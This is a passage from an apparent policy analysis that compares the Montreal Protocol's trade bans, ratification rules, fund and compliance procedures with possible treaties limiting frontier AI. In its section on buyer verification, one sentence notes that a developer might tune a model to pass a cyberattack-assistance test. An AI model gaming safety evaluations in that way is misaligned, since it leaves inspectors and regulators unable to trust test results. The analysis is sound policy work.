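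The bill could do more harm to the American position through its effect on countries that now buy American chips freely. An ally without comparable laws would lose its supply on the same day as China, and Chinese chip makers would gain a large group of customers if they had enough chips to sell them. Phasing in the ban, or exempting countries that had begun passing the required laws, would give Chinese chip makers less of an opening. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave each other a year's notice even for the ban on trade in the chemicals themselves.

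Only the export ban in the sponsors' bill depends on what other countries do. The freeze on American data centres, which Fetterman attacked, would last until Congress passed the domestic laws and expressly ended it, whatever China did. Hassabis and Amodei offered to slow down if others did. To match that offer, a bill would have to make the domestic freeze conditional too, for example by starting it only when China began its own. That would answer the charge of handing over the lead, but it would also let either government block both freezes by doing nothing.

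## Getting enough producing countries in first

A trade ban hurts a country outside the treaty only if that country cannot get the banned goods elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol came close to meeting this condition from the day it took effect, because a few economies made and used most of the world's CFCs and the treaty could not take effect without them. Some stages of AI production have even fewer suppliers, but no agreement includes all of them, and China already makes its own chips and models.

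### The CFC market and the rule for starting

The OECD report gives consumption of CFCs and halons in 1986, weighted by ozone damage. American industry then used about a third of the world's CFCs, which implies a world total of roughly 1.09 million tonnes. The shares below are estimates based on that total.

| Country or bloc | Consumption in 1986 (tonnes) | Approximate share of the world total |
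|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | 33% |
| European Community | 343,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 12% |
| Russia (then in the Soviet Union) | 129,000 | 12% |
| China | 46,600 | 4% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 1% |

Under Article 16, the Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force. If governments met these conditions later, the Protocol would take effect 90 days afterward. The two-thirds rule was much harder to meet than the requirement for eleven ratifications, since the European Community alone had twelve members.

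Two thirds of the estimated total was about 728,000 tonnes. The United States and the Community together had 707,000, so they also needed Japan, the Soviet Union or several smaller users. If the United States had stayed out, every other country would have had to ratify, and if the Community had, nearly every other country would. Each could therefore block the treaty in practice, but each could also ratify knowing that the rules would almost certainly apply to its largest competitor. The deadlines in Article 4 ran from the same starting date, so no government had to stop trading with non-parties before the other big economies had accepted the same duty.

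Article 16 measured countries' use of the controlled chemicals rather than their production, but in 1986 the largest users were mostly also the largest producers. Their chemical companies supplied the home market and sold the surplus abroad. Most countries that used little had no factories making the chemicals and bought from those companies. When the trade bans began, the main exporting countries were already parties, and most non-parties were their customers.

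China was an exception because it made its own CFCs. It used about 0.04 kilograms per person in 1986, compared with 1.5 in the United States, so the Protocol could start without it. But the Protocol would have failed later if Chinese use had caught up. The parties dealt with that problem through the Multilateral Fund after the treaty was in force.

Later amendments to the treaty needed fewer ratifications to take effect. According to the OECD, two thirds of the parties must normally ratify an amendment, but the amendments adopted up to then had each set the threshold at 20 ratifications. This carried little risk once the big producers had joined, because the treaty already covered the CFCs of the ratifying countries' competitors.

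### Who makes what in AI

Chip companies specialise so narrowly that no country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips use. TSMC and the memory makers both depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind.

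| Stage | Leading producer | Other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | United States | China |
| Making advanced chips | Taiwan | South Korea, United States, China (with older methods) |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | United States |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Japan (older types) |
| Frontier models | United States | China |
| Open-weight models | China | United States, France |

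A ban on exporting hardware would need the agreement of about five governments: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. That is fewer than the ozone treaty needed, but a refusal by any one of them could leave a gap in the ban. Including Taiwan would also be legally difficult, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object to a treaty that did. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an AI agreement could do the same.

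A threshold based on use, like the one in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, would miss some of the producing countries. The Netherlands and Taiwan account for a small part of the world's AI use, but an export ban on hardware would fail without them.

China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), though he was defending American export policy, so his judgement was not neutral. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing an estimate published the same year.

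Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models for anyone to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If the best open-weight models are Chinese, they must trail the American frontier by at least as much as Chinese models in general do, which is seven months or more. A country with no AI industry could then run a model perhaps a year old without anyone's permission, provided it had enough chips. Parties could withhold only the newest models from it.

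### When a holdout can supply itself

In the earlier ten-country example, joining cost a country 4 and each broken trade link cost it 1, so a lone outsider lost 9 and did better by joining. Suppose instead that one country makes its own chips and models, and that each broken link costs it only 0.3. With the nine others inside, it loses 2.7 by staying out and saves 4. It is 1.3 better off outside, and the parties have no further members to recruit against it. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula puts its tipping point at

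4.5 + 4/(2 × 0.3) ≈ 11.2

which is more than the number of other countries. For the ban to keep this country in, each link would have to cost it more than 4/9, or about 0.44.

Its decision could still change if joining cost less. A government that worried about its own developers' models might see the rules as partly a benefit and put the cost of joining at 2.5. The loss of 2.7 in trade would then be enough to make it join. Otherwise the parties would have to pay it at least 1.3, as the Montreal Protocol's parties paid India and China, or offer it something it could not make for itself.

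The self-sufficient country also affects everyone else's choice, because it can sell to countries that leave. Staying in costs each of the nine ordinary members 5, which is 4 plus 1 for its lost trade with the outsider. Leaving breaks a member's links with the other eight, which would cost it 8 if it had nowhere else to buy. But if the outsider can replace enough of what the members sold to bring the cost of each lost link below 0.625, leaving costs less than 5 and the member is better off leaving. Its departure makes the next more likely, because the next member faces a cost of 6 for staying and has only seven links to lose, so it would leave if each cost less than about 0.86.

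This is the rival trading bloc that DeSombre thought India and China could have formed. China's ability to form one in AI depends on what the parties withhold. If Bessent is right about chips, Chinese factories could not soon replace American hardware for many other countries, so a chip ban would be effective. A ban on access to American models would be much less effective, because countries can already use Chinese open-weight models instead.

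Withholding also gives countries a reason to become self-sufficient. Bessent attributed China's low orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, to its effort to build its own chip industry. In Europe, eight large companies agreed in December 2026 to work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Their projects include computing capacity from ASML and the French developer Mistral, and chip design centres. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen justified the effort by pointing out that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

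If such efforts cut the cost of a broken link by a tenth each year, a cost that started at 1 would fall below 0.44 in about eight years, and the ban would no longer keep that country in the agreement. CFC producers had no comparable reason to build new capacity, because demand for the chemicals was about to disappear.

### The United States and its allies

A coalition of this kind already exists for supply chains. In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of its Pax Silica initiative, with Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. With the Netherlands, the group would include every hardware producer needed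 for a chip ban except Taiwan.

The declaration, however, has a different purpose from a reciprocity clause. Its signatories promise to protect sensitive technology and to make their supply chains less dependent on any one source. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* reports that they drew it up with China in mind. It sets no limits on the signatories' own frontier developers, so there are no common rules for a holdout to match. The American government is unlikely to propose such rules soon. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

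American export controls have also weakened the threat of a trade ban. On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the interim rule as adding scrutiny to processor exports to several countries and restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. A government that has already lost this access has little more to lose by rejecting an AI treaty. The parties could offer to restore it, but China's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that only the best chips would tempt it to join.

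An allied coalition would put the most pressure on countries that buy chips and have no realistic way to make them. But if its members stopped advancing for a year, a Chinese industry seven months behind could pass them, unless the chip restrictions slowed it enough. The coalition is therefore better suited to mild rules, such as testing before release, than to a long halt.

### The United States and China together

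If both countries joined, almost every country that stayed out would depend on the parties for chips and the newest models. The Montreal Protocol's parties were in roughly that position after India and China joined. The two governments have begun to talk, but about a much narrower subject.

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in September 2026, within their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the alert system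 at the White House that month, and that the American side said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

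Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must take part in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement. According to a Fox News report cited by Mint, Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations. That is hard to reconcile with the opposition to international rules he expressed on the same trip. Officials expected the two to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

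None of this limits what a developer may build. The ozone talks were at a similar stage with the Vienna Convention of 1985, two and a half years before the Protocol.

Leaving chips out of the talks probably made them easier to start, but it also removed the concession China would most want in return for limits. Another weakness of a treaty between the two countries is that each could largely manage without the other's trade, so the threat of a ban would do little to make either comply. Finke similarly thinks the main reason for great powers to comply with an agreement to limit AI would be to protect their reputations, unless each can physically stop the others' data centres, for example by holding one of the keys needed to run them.

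### Middle powers and the Paris call

On 9 November 2026 leaders and chief executives in Paris signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs from the one in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, partly because the call stayed open to new endorsements.

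| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | From the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face. From Europe: Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn. From Canada: Cohere. From Japan: Sakana AI | The same without Sakana AI |
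| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Global News also names Japan among the initial endorsers, so the longer list of governments is probably the more current one. The wording differs slightly between versions. The Dutch text and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) list verification as an urgent priority, but the Canadian text lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

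The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all three groups promised to share information on serious incidents.

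These are the beginnings of common rules that a reciprocity clause could refer to. But the call is voluntary and has no trade terms, and its signatories did not say what would happen if one of them broke its promises. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

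BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Three large American companies had signed without their government, which has no parallel in the ozone treaty. Their signatures are useful because they suggest that the promised rules would not burden those companies much. Still, only the American government can stop American chips from leaving the country.

The Netherlands has more leverage than any other signatory because it can refuse export licences for ASML's machines. It would find it very hard to use that leverage against the United States, because the machines contain American parts and cutting supply to American or Taiwanese chip factories would also hurt the European developers who need the chips.

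A restriction on imports would be more believable. The signatories could admit AI services only from developers that meet the Paris commitments, and companies that had already signed would have a reason to support this against rivals that had not. But if Google refused, the restriction would hurt users of its services, so governments would probably have to start small, for example with their own purchases of AI.

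Britain hopes to go further, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of reporting by Politico. One person familiar with the plan called it almost a coalition of the willing, and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval, and Politico expected him to begin with private talks.

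### Writing a starting rule for AI

The memberships of these groups, set against what each country produces, show how far any of them is from the ozone treaty's starting position:

| Producer | Main contribution | Paris call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, frontier models | No | Yes |
| China | Its own chips, open-weight models | No | No |
| Taiwan | Advanced chipmaking | No | No |
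| South Korea | Memory chips | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Yes | Expected |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Yes | Yes |

A drafter could copy Article 16 most directly by setting the threshold as a share of the world's compute. The number chosen would determine whether the treaty could start without China. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70 per cent and China 15 per cent. A two-thirds threshold would let the United States start the treaty with ten small allies and without China. A threshold above 85 per cent would guarantee that China was a founder, but either country could then block the treaty by not joining. Governments would also have to agree on each country's share, which is harder for compute than it was for CFCs because companies can keep the size of their data centres secret.

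Naming the countries that must ratify a treaty avoids arguments over measurement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named states, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and by 40 others. It entered into force in 1970, two years after it opened for signature. A longer list is riskier. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify and has still not taken effect.

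For AI, which countries must ratify first depends on what the parties would withhold from non-parties. A clause restricting chips needs the hardware producers, and China's absence would weaken it slowly, as Chinese factories improved. A clause restricting access to models would be weak from the start without China. One possible compromise is to bring the common rules and the hardware ban into force once the hardware producers have ratified, and to delay the strictest limits on training until China has too. The first members would then take on few obligations that could threaten their lead, and China would know that its ratification would trigger the strictest limits.

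### If a non-signatory catches up

A country outside the agreement may gain on even a well-chosen group of founders. Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China that would cap the compute used to train a model, with some less capable states still outside. Parties could raise the cap in steps as the risks became easier to manage. He surveyed eight earlier treaties or treaty systems, including the ozone treaty, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most specify how an individual state may leave.

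If the agreement said nothing about leaving, a party would have to rely on the general law of treaties, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks such a change might include a non-signatory having a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. He recommends an explicit clause allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, though he warns that such clauses have a mixed record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has one, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

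The notice period for withdrawal should reflect how quickly a rival could catch up. In his scenario, a non-signatory obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let the parties build in time to stay ahead. That is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. The Montreal Protocol lets a party leave only after four years of obligations, with a year's notice.

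A short notice period for withdrawal makes a government more willing to sign, because it can leave if the agreement goes wrong. It also makes the trade ban easier to evade, because a state could join, buy chips and leave four months later with a larger stock than it could have bought as a non-party.

Finke's scenario leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make the chips but are not in NATO. His four months also depend on the assumption that the parties cannot reliably prevent or predict a build-up of compute elsewhere. If the chipmaking countries were parties and refused to supply non-signatories, a rival without its own chip factories would need much longer than four months to gather the chips. The parties could then safely require longer notice from any country that wanted to leave.

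## Offering holdouts substitutes, money and time

Besides using a trade ban to raise the cost of staying out of a treaty, parties can lower the cost of joining. For a country that can supply itself, lowering that cost may be the only thing that works. The self-sufficient country in the ten-country example would have joined if the other nine had cut its cost of joining from 4 to below 2.7. The cost of joining the Montreal Protocol fell because companies developed replacements for CFCs, and because rich countries paid poorer ones to adopt them and gave them ten extra years to do it.

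### What DuPont could sell, and when

DuPont began looking for alternatives to CFCs in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. In a September 1986 position statement (the OECD dates the announcement to October), DuPont said several compounds were safe enough and had the right physical properties for some existing uses, but not all. Industry already made one of them, CFC-22, in large quantities. It could have replaced CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if manufacturers had redesigned the equipment, but neither the market nor regulators had given them a reason to.

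DuPont had forecast that substitutes would take five years, given the right incentives. That allowed for toxicity tests, new plants and changes to customers' equipment, so most of the work could not begin until somebody was willing to pay for it. In March 1988, company officials still put the main replacements for refrigeration at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. This fits DuPont's condition about incentives, since governments had adopted the Protocol only six months earlier.

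DuPont at first supported only limited controls. In 1986 it saw no immediate danger at the emission levels of the time and wanted a worldwide limit while research continued. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to the critical Greenpeace case study *Du Pont*. Later that month the company called for a total phase-out.

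In the meantime, a NASA-led review published in 1988 had found small but statistically significant changes in ozone between 1979 and 1986 and identified CFCs as a likely cause (Gallagher 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found the same management in place throughout, so new managers do not explain DuPont's reversal. Commercial motives may also have mattered, since DuPont led the search for substitutes.

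### Why the forecasts were wrong

DuPont twice forecast what would have replaced CFCs by 2000. The OECD report gives both sets of figures:

| Replacement | Share forecast in 1989 | Share forecast in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | 30% | 11% |
| HFCs | 9% | 15% |
| Alternatives that are not fluorocarbons | 32% | 49% |

Conservation and reuse account for the rest. The OECD gives their share as 25 per cent for 1989 and 29 per cent for 1993, but it probably swapped the two figures, because the columns add up to 96 and 104 per cent as printed.

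DuPont and its competitors hoped to sell HCFCs and HFCs in place of CFCs. In four years, the share of the old CFC market that these chemicals were expected to take fell from 39 per cent to 26 per cent, while the share expected to go to water, hydrocarbons, redesigned processes and other alternatives rose to about half. DuPont had misjudged its own market, although it had perhaps the best information about CFCs.

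Many of the surprising alternatives came from companies that used CFCs. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. A Canadian company, Demilec, made insulating foam with water as the blowing agent and sold it for less than its competitors charged. The German manufacturer Foron sold refrigerators that used propane and butane as refrigerants. A chemical company asked to replace CFCs would naturally look for another chemical. The users knew their own processes better, but had little reason to re-examine those processes while CFCs were cheap and legal.

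The treaty gave manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes. In The Indian Express (2026), Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho, who campaign for stronger climate treaties, argue that its binding schedules let manufacturers know when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. In *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, Frieherr writes that the treaty and DuPont's decision to comply started a race that drew in start-ups as well as large companies.

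Not everyone accepted that the change was cheap. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman, 2010) put the cost to refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade, including $28 billion to $42 billion for car air conditioners and $4.4 billion to $5 billion for chillers, the large cooling units used in buildings. An American free-market think tank posted the study in 2010, but it was evidently written earlier, because it treats the phase-out as still to come.

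Chiller owners, at least, recovered some of the cost through savings. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, owners had converted or replaced 45 per cent of existing chillers by 2000, and the more efficient machines saved them $480 million a year. Savings at that rate would cover Lieberman's estimate for chillers in about ten years. Some owners would have bought efficient machines anyway, so not all of the savings can be attributed to the phase-out. The figure also excludes car air conditioning, where Lieberman expected most of the expense.

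### Why a company with a substitute wants everyone bound

A company developing a substitute for a cheap chemical must spend heavily before the first sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it spends $400 million on testing a new refrigerant and building a plant, and then earns $1 on every kilogram. If only its home country bans the old chemical and buys 30 million kilograms of the new one each year, the company needs more than 13 years to recover its money. If every country bans the old chemical and buyers take 100 million kilograms a year, it needs four years.

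The patents on CFCs had also expired in the 1940s, according to Smith, so any competent chemical company could make them. A new compound offered the leaders a chance to pull ahead again, and INSEAD's *Industry CFC Replacement Strategies* (1993), a business school case, describes DuPont and the British company ICI competing for advantage in the market after CFCs. DuPont expressed its position more diplomatically in a 1986 statement, arguing that control measures raised questions of trade and economic fairness, so only cooperation among countries would be effective.

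Companies still had almost no substitutes to show on the eve of the signing, so existing substitutes do not explain why the United States led the talks. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, written for an American group that advocates carbon import fees, comes close to saying that they do. Industry's fear of being the only one regulated came before the substitutes, which then gave companies a further reason to want rules that reached every competitor.

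### Ten extra years and the Multilateral Fund

According to the OECD, the negotiators reasoned that the ten-year delay for developing countries would ease the cost of moving to more expensive substitutes and do little extra damage, because these countries used so little of the controlled chemicals. The delay also let them wait until companies elsewhere had worked out which substitutes were good. By 1995, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved phase-out programmes had promised to finish before the 2010 deadline.

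The delay had a drawback for the countries it was meant to help. It divided the world market between old and new technology, and some developing countries worried that their manufacturers would lose customers by staying with the old.

The Multilateral Fund paid the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra money a country spent because of the treaty. It financed factory conversions, training and national plans. Developed countries contributed according to the United Nations scale of assessments, and each could give up to a fifth of its share as direct aid to another country.

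Fourteen countries sit on the Fund's Executive Committee, seven developed and seven developing. They aim for consensus, but a vote needs a two-thirds majority within each group. That means five of the seven members, so any three in either group can block a decision. At the World Bank, by contrast, votes depend largely on shareholdings. Under the Fund's rules, India or China could join without leaving donors to decide alone which of its costs qualified for funding.

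The Fund's budgets, in the money of the time, show that the payments did not end when the last country joined:

| Period | Agreed budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $240 million, including $80 million for India and China |
| 1994–1996 | $510 million |
| 1997–1999 | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million |

IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges* describes the 2024–2026 budget as the largest ever. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for the next period. Only $360 million of that is new money. The other $335 million is unspent funds from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which calls the total adequate. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the parties' expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. The agreed budget covers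 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked the parties to repeat the earlier budget of about $965 million.

Funding has cost fairly little per country. According to the Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment*, first-stage plans for cutting HFCs in 91 countries have received $174.5 million, an average of under $2 million each, and almost all parties have met their first targets. The Multilateral Fund reports $138.2 million of projects for 2025. In the 1990s the World Bank expected its $250 million of projects to end more than 50,000 tonnes of annual use, at about $5,000 a tonne. The UN Development Programme's projects averaged nearly $8,000 a tonne.

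But the money arrived slowly. By June 1997 the UN Development Programme had spent only $62 million of its $158 million. Technology also caused friction, because developing countries had wanted it on "preferential and non-commercial terms" and the treaty offers only "fair and most favourable conditions". They did secure a clause acknowledging that their capacity to meet their obligations would depend on receiving the money and technology. A holdout that remembers the 2026 budget would want a similar clause, since rich countries have less reason to be generous once everyone has joined. Zaelke and Osho write in The New Indian Express (2026) that an obligation becomes credible when countries have the means to fulfil it.

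### Having a substitute and being able to recognise it

CFC-free refrigerators helped the treaty because they kept food as cold as the old kind and people could tell the two apart. Households lost nothing by switching. Inspectors could test the gas inside, so governments could block the old kind, and shoppers could read the label, so shops could advertise the new one.

Circuit boards had only the first advantage, because not even a laboratory could tell which ones had been cleaned with CFCs. This defeated the proposed trade ban on the boards but not the CFC phase-out, since governments could count tonnes of solvent at a small number of chemical plants. A treaty can work even if nobody can recognise a substitute, as long as governments can count something further up the supply chain.

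### What a compliant AI model would replace

How much a buyer gives up by choosing a compliant AI model depends on the rule. If developers must pass a safety test before release, buyers get the same model a few weeks later. A company that uses it to translate contracts or answer customers would hardly notice. If the rule caps training compute, buyers get a weaker model than the developer could have built, and the difference grows over time.

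The size of that difference is easy to sketch. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier example of a chip ban, and that developers without a cap quadruple their compute every year, which is an invented figure. After one year the uncapped developer has improved by 4 × 3 = 12 times, measured in effective computation, and the capped developer by 3. The uncapped developer passed the factor of 3 after

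ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44 years

or a little over five months. The capped model is therefore almost seven months behind where it would have been. American developers who started seven months ahead of their Chinese rivals, the gap that Finke assumes, would lose the lead in about a year if only they accepted the cap.

If the parties also stopped the rival from adding chips, the rival too would improve by a factor of only 3 each year and the lead would hold. Withholding chips would thus help keep the compliant product competitive, as better refrigerants did in the ozone case, but only until the rival could make enough chips of its own.

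Chemists could remove the chlorine from refrigerants and keep the cooling, but in AI the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that finds security flaws for a company's engineers can also find them for a thief. Safeguards can separate some uses from others, for example by making the model refuse certain requests, and a compliant model may well be the better product for a hospital or a bank that wants predictable behaviour. But a less capable model, however safe, would not meet the needs of a defence ministry that wants the most capable one in the world.

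### Whether a buyer could tell

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't tell from its answers how much compute the developer used in training or which tests it ran, and can learn little about what the developer does with stronger models inside the company. A digital signature could prove that a service comes from a certified developer, much as a label does on a refrigerator, but nobody can inspect the model at the border to check whether the certification is accurate.

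Rules about how a model behaves are easier to check than rules about how its developer built it. An inspector with access to a model can test whether it will help with a cyberattack, although the developer might have tuned it to pass the test. Testing the model can't show that its training run stayed under a compute cap. For that, the inspector needs records from the data centre. In this respect, a model trained under a cap is more like a circuit board cleaned with CFC solvent than a refrigerator that contains CFCs. The closest equivalent to tracking the solvent would be counting chips and large training runs.

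### What the parties could offer

Parties could guarantee a holdout's companies and public services access to models that have passed the common tests. These would replace the foreign models that the holdout's users already buy, and a digital signature would let users recognise the approved ones. The holdout's own developers, however, would gain only competitors. A better offer to them would be the right to submit their models for the same audit and sell those that pass in every party's market. Similarly, the Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid to convert Indian factories, which a supply of foreign refrigerators would have put out of business.

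Parties could guarantee a holdout supervised rental of chips in their data centres. Of the possible offers, this is the closest equivalent to CFC-free refrigerators, since rented chips do the same work as owned ones and inspectors can monitor their use. But the holdout would depend on the parties, who could cut off access in any later quarrel. A long contract would reduce that risk, as would putting the data centres on the holdout's own soil with inspectors inside.

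Money on the scale of the ozone fund would not buy much computing power for AI. At 2025 prices, the $695 million agreed for 2027 to 2029 would have bought about 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That many chips could serve universities and hospitals in many countries, but the developer in the earlier example wanted 100,000 for one training run.

**Shared safety tools.** Parties could give holdouts test suites, monitoring software and methods for shutting a model down. These cost little to copy and would make compliance cheaper. But they give a holdout little reason to join, because the parties would want it to have these tools even if it stayed out. Article 4 exempted equipment for recycling or destroying CFCs from its restrictions for the same reason. Some tools need more care, since a test of how well a model breaks into networks could also help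 someone train a model to do it.

An AI fund could pay for audits, inspectors and secure data centres, because these costs can be invoiced. It would struggle to compensate a strong holdout for the loss that matters most to it, the model it did not build. Nobody can say what a lead would have been worth, and a government paid to abandon a training run would have a strong incentive to announce a large one. The ozone fund faced a similar problem with China's halon plants.

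Extra time is also harder to give. The ozone treaty's ten-year delay did limited harm because it went to countries that used few of the chemicals, but the same delay for a country that already trains frontier models would exempt the activity an AI treaty is meant to cover. The ozone treaty offered the delay only to countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, and an AI treaty could likewise offer it only to countries below a threshold of total AI compute. That limit would have to take effect quickly, because a country that started at a hundredth of the threshold and doubled its compute every year would reach it in under seven years, before a ten-year delay ran out.

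### Whether AI developers want what DuPont wanted

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered to hold back if others did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google, DeepMind's parent company, did not.

These developers share DuPont's worry about being the only ones bound. A developer that has already paid for testing staff and secure facilities would also gain if the law forced its rivals to pay for them, and a large company can bear those costs more easily than a small one. Governments therefore have reason to look closely at which rules the leaders support, especially since DuPont's first preference was for a limit it thought it could accept.

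DuPont hoped to sell new chemicals in place of CFCs, and nobody would have paid more for them without a ban. A frontier developer under a pause, by contrast, has nothing new to sell in place of the model it is holding back. It would keep selling its current models, which is tolerable for a few months but less so if investors have paid for the next one. Companies that publish their weights are in an even worse position, because they cannot add a safeguard or shutdown mechanism to copies that other people have already downloaded.

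Testing requirements are closer to the CFC case than a pause is, because a developer can sell a model that has passed. The clause could strengthen developers' interest in testing by making one audit valid in every party's market, so that a developer pays for the tests once and its untested rivals lose all those customers. A company that offers restraint on a condition gives up nothing until somebody meets the condition. Within a month, DuPont went from resisting dramatic cuts to calling for a total phase-out, and its spending on tests and plants was better evidence of what it expected than either statement. Comparable evidence for AI would be developers paying for outside audits, or building the equipment that makes them possible, before any law requires it.

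## Deciding who complies and catching evasion

A clause that rewards countries for complying requires someone to determine which countries comply. This was easier for the ozone parties than it will be under an AI agreement, because they could express their main obligations in tonnes a year. Even so, they relied mostly on figures that governments reported about themselves, and those figures showed no sign of the treaty's best-known violation.

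### How outsiders earned the right to trade

In 1992 Colombia had not yet joined the protocol, but it had sent its data to the secretariat and to the meeting, and the parties found that it met the controls and could keep trading with them. The exemption in UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* ran from 1 January 1993, when the wider export ban began, until Colombia's membership took effect.

At the same meeting, UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* allowed any non-party that declared itself in full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 to keep buying the chemicals from parties until the next annual meeting. The Implementation Committee, a small group of parties, would comment on the data before the full meeting decided. A government could therefore keep buying on its own word until its claim was reviewed.

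The committee turned down some countries, accepting 13 of the 22 whose data it considered, according to Victor (1996) in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. In late 1993, UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which were still ratifying the London Amendment and had sent figures for 1992. To keep the exemption, they had to send figures for 1993. The secretariat was to tell the other non-parties that the trade restrictions applied to them. A year later, the parties accepted the new figures from Poland and Turkey and asked for another set by March 1995 (UNEP's *Decision VI/4*).

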